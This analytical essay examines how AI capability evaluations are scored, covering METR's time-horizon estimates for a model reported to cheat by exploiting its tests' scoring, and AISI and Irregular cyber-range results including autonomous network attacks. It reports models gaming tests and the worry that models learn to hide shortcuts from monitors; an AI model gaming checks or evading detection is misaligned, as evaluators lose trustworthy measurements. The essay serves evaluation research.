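Changing the success rate from 30% to 70% changes the time horizon by a factor of more than 200, which is more than an ordinary reader would expect even from such a big difference. The cause is the shallow curve in the last row. Success falls only from 80% to 70% as tasks get 16 times longer, and at that rate it would reach 50% only on much longer tasks. Reporting the success rate for each band of task lengths, alongside the time horizon, would show readers how much of the estimate is extrapolation.

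### Why discarding is not neutral

Discarding the cheating attempts is a compromise between counting them as successes and counting them as failures, but it filters attempts by what happened during them. If models cheat mostly when honest work is going badly, this removes likely failures and makes the time horizon too long.

Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated also left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks. In the invented example, if the model had cheated in all 20 attempts at the 16-hour tasks, discarding them would leave only the one-hour results, and curves of any slope would fit that single point equally well. A real model's curve would still be based on results from short and medium tasks, but if the model passes most of those, they provide little information about the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

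That is probably why the interval for the discarded version runs from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and refitting the curve every time. When few long tasks are left, some samples contain almost none that Sol failed, so the curve is nearly flat and the time horizon is extremely long.

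Repeating each cheating attempt until the model finishes without cheating would replace the missing results but leave the bias, because the success rate would still cover only attempts in which the model did not cheat. Closing the loophole and rerunning all the attempts at that task would be better. METR says that a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so this may be hard to fit in before a release.

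### Which treatment suits which question

Counting cheats as failures measures how often the model does the job within the rules. A company wants to know this before giving a model a week's programming. Counting this way is also a sensible default for judging whether a model could automate AI research, because a model that reads the answer from a hidden file has not discovered anything, and research problems don't come with such a file.

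The same rule, scoring cheating as failure, gives only a lower bound on what the model could do honestly, because an attempt spent on cheating doesn't show whether the ordinary route would have worked. An upper bound matters more for ruling out danger. METR thinks the wording of the instructions and of the scaffold's prompts can change how often a model cheats, so a developer might measure a longer time horizon for Sol by telling it more firmly to follow the rules.

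Even the lower bound depends on detecting cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR flags suspicious attempts using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged attempts before changing any scores. Honest solutions that look suspicious could still be marked down wrongly, though this review should make that less common.

The case for counting cheats as successes is that an attacker doesn't care about the rules of a test. If a model is supposed to break in through one flaw and gets in through another, as GPT-6 Astra once did on ExploitBench, it has still broken in. Sol's exploits against METR's tests also took some hacking skill, which scoring them simply as failures hides.

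But the shortcuts METR describes would not help an attacker much, because a real company's network doesn't contain a list of the hidden tests or the source code of the answer. So 270 hours is not the time horizon Sol would have if an attacker used it. Most of METR's tasks also involve writing software or training models, and it is hard to say what an attacker would want from those.

A better estimate for misuse would count a cheat as a success if the same shortcut could exist outside the test, and as a failure otherwise. This takes judgement, but METR's reviewers already read the flagged attempts, so the extra work would be modest. For Sol, the result would presumably fall between 11.3 and 270 hours, and nearer the lower end if most of the cheats resembled the two examples.

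### GPT-5.4 and the ordinary range of error

METR added GPT-5.4 to its chart in April 2026. Smith's AI-written news item on the result gives a 50% time horizon of about 5.7 hours when exploiting the scoring counts as failure, and 13 hours when it counts as success. The item wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work by itself, so its figures may be unreliable. If they are right, counting cheating as success instead of failure raises GPT-5.4's estimate by a factor of 2.3.

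That is about as large as the uncertainty METR already reports. The confidence intervals for its time horizons often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate, mainly because the suite has so few tasks. A reader who knew only that GPT-5.4's horizon was between 3 and 12 hours would not have changed their mind much on learning how METR scored the cheats.

METR's other analysis choices also matter less than how Sol's cheating is treated. Barry tried a range of changes, and most of them shortened the time horizons of recent models.

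| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Correcting a mistake in how METR fitted the curve (March 2026) | Up to 20% shorter for recent models |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | Perhaps 25% to 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 |
| Treating all tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10% to 15% shorter for recent models |

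The third row is the least certain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably listed as that long partly because someone overestimated them, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian question the shape of the curve. They find that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with task length. A model whose time horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have improved tenfold on METR's chart.

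These corrections are good reasons not to treat 11.3 hours as different from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, but none is nearly large enough to explain the 24-fold gap between 11.3 and 270 hours. That gap comes from a disagreement about what the test should measure, which better statistics can't settle.

### How METR judged the risk

METR said it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

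The trend makes 270 hours hard to believe. Opus 4.6 joined METR's chart in February 2026, and METR's corrected estimate of its horizon is 12 hours. At tenfold growth a year, a leading model four months later would reach about 26 hours, which is inside the confidence intervals for both of the first two treatments. A jump to 270 hours would have been more than a year ahead of the trend and would probably have shown up on other tests.

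Still, the trend is a weak argument in a pre-release test. Developers and outside evaluators test new models partly to find out whether one has broken the trend, and a forecast can't show that. The benchmark scores are better evidence, but they came from the company whose model METR was judging, and METR's summary doesn't name the benchmarks. METR's conclusion was probably right, and it didn't depend on how anyone scored the cheats, because METR had set the time horizon aside. If METR had relied on its standard method alone, it would have reported a model about level with Opus 4.6 and, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out, behind Claude Mythos.

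OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text, since METR had seen confidential information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

OpenAI's figures for misbehaviour use a different denominator. The company replayed coding tasks from its employees and, according to Transformer, found that Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of them. This rate covers more than cheating, including sending sensitive data to unapproved services. Ordinary requests also seldom come with a hidden test to exploit. Sol could therefore misbehave rarely in everyday use and still cheat often in METR's tests, so neither rate can be used in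 place of the other.

### METR's tests since Sol

METR has not settled on a new way to score cheating. Its published method is still to flag suspect attempts and have people rescore them, and the *Progress Report* says METR has improved the automated monitors that look for cheating and deliberate underperformance. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a running list of its less formal research, has no entry about how to count cheats in a time horizon.

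METR has instead come to rely less on the time horizon. Its public chart ends with Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR (2026) based the main finding of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 on a task that involves speeding up the training of a small language model, along with a questionnaire and an interview at Anthropic. It thought the model was a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks whose results a computer can check. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update for METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

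The three treatments would give closer results if models stopped cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could be bad news, because a model might have learned to avoid detection. METR found it reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems.

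Researchers can't easily tell the two explanations apart. A November study in METR's *Notes* found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because something in the environment looks fake. If a model has only become better at hiding its shortcuts, reviewers will flag fewer attempts and the three estimates will agree more closely. But the undetected cheats will count as successes and make all three estimates too high.

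## Computing budgets and scaffolds in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

METR's three estimates for Sol came from scoring the same attempts in different ways. Testers can also change a result before the model starts by choosing how many tokens it may use and which scaffold it runs in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published several studies of how much the token budget affects results in hacking tests.

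An attempt ends when the model solves the task, gives up or runs out of tokens. A model that runs out may have been unable to do the task, or may have needed more tokens. A success rate at a single budget counts both cases as failures and doesn't show how common each is.

### Reading a curve from one set of attempts

A capability curve gives the success rate at every budget up to the largest one tested:

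S(t) = (attempts that succeeded using at most t tokens) / (all attempts)

Testers can measure success rates at several budgets from one set of attempts by giving every attempt a high token cap and recording how many tokens each successful one had used when it succeeded. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, each capped at 50 million tokens, and succeeds in four of them, after 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens. Its success rate is 10% at 2.5 million tokens, 20% at 10 million and 40% at 50 million.

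All ten attempts stay in the denominator at every budget. If two of the failed attempts stopped before 10 million tokens, counting only the attempts that had ended by then would raise the success rate from 20% to 50%.

The right-hand end of the curve is the most useful part for judging risk. If it is flat, more tokens would probably not help that model in that scaffold. If it is still rising, the final score is a lower bound. The left-hand end is less reliable, because a model told it has a small budget may work differently from one told it has a large budget.

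### What larger budgets added

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes a joint study with Irregular. Each organisation ran part of its private task set on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and reads the result. Both used compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary so that the model can keep working when the full record is too long for it to read at once.

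Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. This is a share of tasks, so an individual model's success rate didn't necessarily rise by 8 percentage points. The share is small, but the tasks that take more tokens to solve tend to be the harder ones, where a new ability would show up first.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. To show why the budget matters, AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. If this continued, another 25 points would take a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

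In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same thing happens outside hacking. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. They also reused AISI's data from two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

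| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
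| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column adjusts for how far each budget rose. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets above the usual level would improve scores little on the two software benchmarks. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench came from only 37% more tokens. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, although this estimate is rough because the gain varied a lot between models. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain because it comes from 12 tasks.

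The size of a reported gain depends on the starting budget as well as the final one. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from mid-2026, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is compatible with the much smaller gains in the table, which start from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens.

On the hacking puzzles, all ten models with data were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a gain of as little as 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement. They count 71 tasks in the suite, so the 8% in the March study probably means about six tasks.

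A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, counting any right answer instead of only the first raised the average success rate from about 24% to about 42%. This rule is better suited to hacking than to questions whose answers the user can't check.

Published results often leave out the limits needed to interpret them. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources for scores on their five main benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 57 gave no cost limit and 34 did not give the number of attempts per task.

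### "The Last Ones": finished attacks and average steps

In March 2026 AISI also reported how seven models performed on two cyber ranges it had built. One, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has about 20 machines in four subnetworks, and the model starts without any passwords. To steal data from a protected internal database, it has to complete 32 steps, including finding flaws, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

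In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Today gives GPT-5.5's first result as 2 of 10. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, without explaining the change, and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

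| Model | Attacks finished | Estimated chance of at least one finish in three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 53% |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | 71% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 97% |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 of 10 and 31% to 83% for 6 of 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear 37% of the time. The newer version also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished that range before.

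AISI also reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of 32 steps in April, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's three finished attacks account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average. Most of the gap between the two models' averages therefore comes from the three finished attacks.

AISI based its main conclusion on the completed attacks. It judged that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. Three successes are enough to support that claim because it concerns whether the model can do this, not how often. An average of 22 steps alone could not have supported it, since ten attempts that all stopped at step 22 would have the same average without any of them stealing the data.

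The average is still useful for comparing models that never finish, and for attacks in which a person takes over partway. But steps differ in difficulty, so going from 16 to 22 steps may be a much bigger or smaller improvement than going from 10 to 16. AISI's averages for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex cover 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, so part of any change at that point could come from the smaller sample.

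The token budget changed the conclusion about risk. According to AISI, no model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens, it would have recorded no finished attacks by any model, and Mythos Preview would have looked like a modest improvement on Opus 4.6.

More attempts would not have made up for the lower cap. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use as much computing as one of 100 million, but none would have finished. The best way to divide a budget depends on the task. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, splitting a fixed budget into ten short attempts raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. But on FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

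The attack was also easier than a real one because the range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. It planned to build harder ranges and has since tested models on a hardened network called Zero Energy.

Failures on a range also need careful interpretation. In April, Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck on the office computers that come before that equipment, so the failure doesn't show how skilled it is with industrial systems.

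### A time horizon at 2.5 million tokens

AISI also measures a time horizon for hacking. Its method is similar to METR's but uses a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they are similar to those in AISI's suite. The task lengths come from experts' recorded times for just over a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest.

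In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier model is left out, so it doesn't depend on one unusual result.

The suite is now too easy to measure the newest models well. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

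AISI acknowledges that the low cap understates what models can do. It keeps the cap partly because success rates without it are too high for the method to give a time horizon. A deliberately restricted test can still compare models with each other, but it shouldn't be used to estimate what an attacker could achieve.

Later in the year, AISI nevertheless estimated time horizons at 50 million tokens. It found that the best models' 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours between the two budgets. The 14-hour estimate is longer than any task in the suite, so it depends on extending the fitted curve, as METR's longest estimates for Sol do.

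The token cap affects the trend as well as the level. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A difference that large would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. A fixed token budget therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison over time, because newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low cap hides more of their ability. The price per token has also tended to fall, so a fixed number of tokens doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of money.

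AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. As a rule of thumb, an hour of human work takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week takes billions. A fixed token cap would therefore cut off the longest tasks first and make a model's time horizon look too short. The rule has many exceptions. For example, Mythos Preview used under 2.5 million tokens to solve tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

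### Best-harness rates

AISI uses a simple, fixed scaffold. Irregular uses different scaffolds in FrontierCyber, a suite of challenges against real phones, databases and other systems. *FrontierCyber* explains that each challenge fixes the goal, starting access, tools and budget, but not the route. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports "best-harness" success rates for each level of difficulty, taken from whichever scaffold did best. Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges (10%) at least once.

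In its later report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits Sol with solving 34 of 226 challenges from Irregular (15%). The rise doesn't show that Sol had improved, because the set of challenges had grown. Irregular also warns against comparing results from different dates, because flaws become public and manufacturers patch their systems.

Reporting the best score from several scaffolds run on the same tasks tends to overstate the success rate, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks under any of three scaffolds. Each scaffold's score will typically be off by about 11 percentage points through chance alone, and the best of the three scores will average about 59%. The overstatement grows with more scaffolds or fewer tasks.

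Choosing the better scaffold separately for each type of task can raise the score further. Arjmandi compared two scaffolds on 80 coding tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 49% with one and 50% with the other. Taking the better scaffold for software projects and the better one for programming contests would give 55.6% from the same attempts. Some of that gain may be real, since one scaffold may suit contest problems better, but testers would have to try the same combination on new tasks to find out how much.

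Arjmandi's tasks probably exaggerate such differences. In an earlier round, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each in its maker's scaffold, got different results on 24 of 256 tasks, and Arjmandi included all 24 in the final set of 80. The study also can't show that the two scaffolds are equally good on average. For Opus 4.8, the confidence interval runs from a 10-point disadvantage for the maker's scaffold to a 7.5-point advantage.

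The usual remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and report its success rate on another. Rerunning the chosen scaffold on the same tasks also removes most of the bias due to lucky attempts. Testers need neither step to show that Sol can break into a particular system, since one verified break-in is enough. The bias affects success rates, and it affects comparisons between models when testers tried more scaffolds with one model than with another.

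### When errors differ between scaffolds

A scaffold can also change which attempts are counted in the denominator. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files. The first, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second gives the model three roles (planner, actor and rater), and the third has it write a full plan before carrying it out.

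A fault in the connection to Anthropic's service ended many attempts early, mostly under the two planning scaffolds. The table shows Claude Opus 4.7's results on the harder of the two levels tested, with 258 attempts per scaffold.

| Scaffold | Correct | Attempts lost to the fault | Rate over all attempts | Rate without the lost attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 144 | 0 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
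| Planner, actor and rater | 180 | 43 | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Plan, then execute | 169 | 53 | 65.5% | 82.4% |

The gap between the best and worst scaffold is 14 points over all attempts and 28 points without the lost ones. Three more of the planner, actor and rater attempts ended in other errors, and excluding those too raises the rate to 84.9%.

Starace treats the results without the lost attempts as the corrected ones. That is reasonable for a connection fault, but the resulting gap of 28 points may be too large. The fault occurred when a scaffold had removed earlier web addresses from the record to save space. This happens in long attempts, which are probably harder than average. If so, the lost attempts would have succeeded less often than the rest. The true gap probably lies between 14 and 28 points, and would be about 22 if half of the lost attempts would have succeeded.

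The gap does not come only from how the scaffolds organise the work, because ReAct also used a different web tool and had no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and excluding the lost attempts, their scores with Opus 4.7 differed by only about 1 point. On the same basis, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 51% with one and 24% with the other, so how a scaffold organises the work can matter a great deal for some models.

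Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. So a developer can't assume that one standard scaffold will be good enough for its next model.

### The strongest result or the attacker's budget

One view is that testers should report the strongest result they can get, because determined attackers will achieve it too. AISI's evidence supports this view when the goal is to rule out danger. Success rates on its hacking tasks were still rising at the highest computing budgets, and its scaffolds are simple, so attackers may do better than its results suggest. Attackers also have longer to experiment than an evaluator with a few weeks before a release.

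The other view is that a test's budget should match what a plausible attacker could spend. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for this and for reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one of its cryptography challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average, which many criminals could afford.

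The spending cap also affects the cost per success. On another of Irregular's challenges, an attempt cost $40.18 on average but a successful one cost only $7.15, because failures kept running until they reached the cap. With a success rate of 4.16%, the cost per success was about $965, including failed attempts. If every success had come within the first $15 of spending, a $15 cap would have cut that to about $350. Setting the cap too low raises the cost per success, because it stops attempts that would have succeeded. AISI and Irregular found both effects in their joint study, where the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew.

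For current hacking tests, the two views conflict less than they seem to. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Almost any attacker could pay that, so a test limited to 2.5 million tokens doesn't represent a poor attacker very well. At the average cost, an evaluator would spend about $3,600 per model on five attempts at each of 71 tasks, which is affordable for a test that informs a release decision. Money becomes a constraint when tasks need billions of tokens or an attacker wants to hit thousands of targets.

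An attacker has to pay for tokens on every attempt, but needs to build or obtain a good scaffold only once, and can copy one that somebody else has published. I would therefore assume that even an attacker with little money has a strong scaffold, unless the scaffold depends on something hard to copy. Irregular argues instead that unsophisticated attackers who can't reproduce the evaluators' scaffold would face higher costs. That is true today for private scaffolds, but it is a weak basis for calling a model safe.

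Cost per success is a poor guide when failure has serious consequences. A spy agency attacking a closely watched network may get only one try before the defenders notice, so its chance of success on a single attempt matters more than the cost. For that attacker, Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on "The Last Ones" are more relevant than its 71% chance of finishing at least once in three attempts.

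A safety decision that depends on a model being unable to do something should use the strongest result, from the largest budget and best scaffold the testers tried. A curve showing the success rate at each price lets readers find the rate for an attacker with less to spend. Prices also make failures easier to interpret because, as Irregular points out, a task that no model has solved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one that the testers abandoned after $2.

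## Zero Energy: success in every completed run

After Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) built a series of harder ranges. Two OpenAI models solved the hardest, Zero Energy, the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded "in every completed run".

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the security firm SpecterOps helped build it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, reviewed the design. The abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra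 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning that its designers worked out the likely attacks and planned defences against them.

AISI's earlier ranges contained a chain of weaknesses for models to find. Zero Energy has no planted route in, so AISI had no ready-made solution script like those in Cybench. If every model had failed, nobody would have known whether the range was very hard or impossible.

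| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | None | None |

Nobody helped the models during the runs. Constantin reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

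### The interrupted run

The word "completed" matters only for GPT-6 Astra, because an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run. Its success rate is 100% if that run is excluded and 92% if it counts as a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all its runs, so its 100% success rate covers every attempt.

A 100% success rate from a dozen runs doesn't show that a model always succeeds. To find the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval after n successes in n runs, testers look for the success rate p at which such a streak would have only a 2.5% chance:

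p^n = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/n)

| Count | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 11 of 11 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 11 of 12 | 92% | 62% to 99.8% |

Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run therefore raises the lower bound by about 10 percentage points. It doesn't change the conclusion that the model can break into this network, because a single success would have been enough to show that.

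Excluding an interrupted run is harmless if the interruption had nothing to do with how the run was going. But in a hacking test, the model might cause the fault itself, for instance by crashing a server it needed, and that should normally count as a failure. AISI attributes this interruption to an unrelated fault, which rules out that problem if the diagnosis is right.

An unrelated fault can still introduce bias, because longer runs have more time to encounter one. If faults occur at random with a 0.2% chance each hour, they interrupt 4% of 20-hour runs and 18% of 100-hour runs. As in Starace's comparison of scaffolds, leaving out the interrupted runs would probably make the success rate too high.

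To judge an exclusion, a reader needs to know what went wrong, how long the run had lasted and how far the model had got. It also helps to know whether the testers restarted any other runs, and whether they knew how the run was going when they excluded it. Only one run was lost here, so the answers can't change the result much. But if faults had stopped five of the 12 runs, "success in every completed run" could have meant a success rate of only 58% across all attempts.

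### Twelve runs on one network

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the wrong unit in its headline. GPT-6.2 Astra passed one test 12 times. The 74% lower bound applies to further attempts at Zero Energy under the same conditions, and is little evidence of how the model would do on other hardened networks. If we count networks instead of runs, the model solved one out of one. The exact lower bound is then 2.5%, and even that assumes the network was picked at random.

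The number of different routes to success also matters. If all 23 successful runs relied on the same flaw, fixing it could sharply reduce the success rate. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits, for example, relied on two flaws.

Another 12 successes on the same network would raise the lower bound on the success rate only from 74% to 86%. They also wouldn't help rank the two Astra models, since both have already reached 100%. Time and cost are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve time and cost were both less than two fifths of GPT-6 Astra's.

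### The conditions behind the 100%

Several conditions applied to the test, and most of them probably affected the success rate.

| Condition | Real situation it resembles | Probable effect on the success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber safeguards off | An attacker with an open model, or a reliable way around a closed model's safeguards | Higher than for the public version |
| Automated defences, but no security staff responding | A company with nobody watching at night or at weekends | Higher than against a closely watched network |
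| Unintended internal access at the start, but no passwords | An attacker who already has a foothold, perhaps through a malicious email | Higher than for an attack from outside |
| No internet access | Few real attacks | Lower, because the model can't look things up or download tools |
| Small network without cloud systems or real users | A small firm | Unclear, because there are fewer ways in but less to search |

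AISI reports results for this combination only, so nobody can use them to estimate how much any one condition mattered. That would take a second set of runs with one condition changed.

A test with the safeguards off doesn't represent an ordinary customer's access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a version with fewer cyber refusals that OpenAI offers to a small group of approved security users and still monitors. Criminals are more likely to use an open model, which anyone can download and run. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability and that their safeguards are easy to bypass. The test therefore resembles an attack that many more people may be able to attempt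 in 2027. That forecast is uncertain because AISI warned that the earlier gap does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

Having no security staff to stop them probably helped the models a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours, long enough for an alert team to notice and disconnect it. But a company whose staff leave at 6pm on Friday and return at 8am on Monday would give an attacker 62 hours, more than either model's median time. AISI says the test does not show whether the models could avoid detection.

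Even good defenders would not necessarily make such attacks rare. Suppose staff stop nine in ten attacks and the rest succeed. An attacker who tries ten similar companies would have a 65% chance of breaking into at least one, if the outcomes are independent. At $168 per attempt, all ten would cost about $1,700.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, attributes the unintended access to a misconfigured router. The AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the models as having started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network. This makes the result weak evidence about attacks that start outside the network. The comparison with "The Last Ones" probably still holds, because AISI's earlier ranges also start with the attacker having some network access.

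The error complicates the claim that the range had no planted route, because AISI may have left part of one by accident. Real companies also misconfigure routers, so exploiting such a mistake would still be a realistic attack, but we would learn less from it about networks without that mistake.

These conditions multiply. For an attacker who starts outside, the chance of success is roughly

P(usable model) × P(foothold) × P(nobody stops it) × P(success)

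where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Zero Energy measures only the last factor, which is somewhere between 74% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on this network. Suppose the attacker has a usable model, gets a foothold in 20% of companies, and goes unstopped in 30% of those. The overall success rate is then between 4.4% and 6%. If the attacker goes unstopped in only 3%, it is ten times lower. Knowing the last factor more precisely would hardly help.

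For that reason, changing a condition would be more useful than repeating the same set-up. Six successes in six runs with the router fixed would give a less precise result, with a lower bound of 54% rather than 74%, but would answer a more important question. AISI plans a similar change. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

### Headlines and official responses

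Several headlines used the fastest run, including Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). That run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, while the median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. On average, the fastest of 12 runs is faster than about 92% of the runs the model could make.

The Polish headline *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (Benchmark.pl, 2026) means that ChatGPT broke British security in five hours after experts spent months building it. The headline names the wrong version of the system, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's public product, which has safeguards. As Thesis9 points out, it also compares five hours of breaking into a network with five months of building one. A fair comparison would be with the time a human team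 needs to break in. Kovacs's headline, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026), is more defensible because it includes no claim about speed or real networks.

AISI is careful about the limits of the test, but its description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" is easy to misread. The phrase is reasonable as a description of the models' abilities, since they might also solve harder ranges. But their success rate against real companies could be lower than 100%, because three of the test's conditions probably raised the rate.

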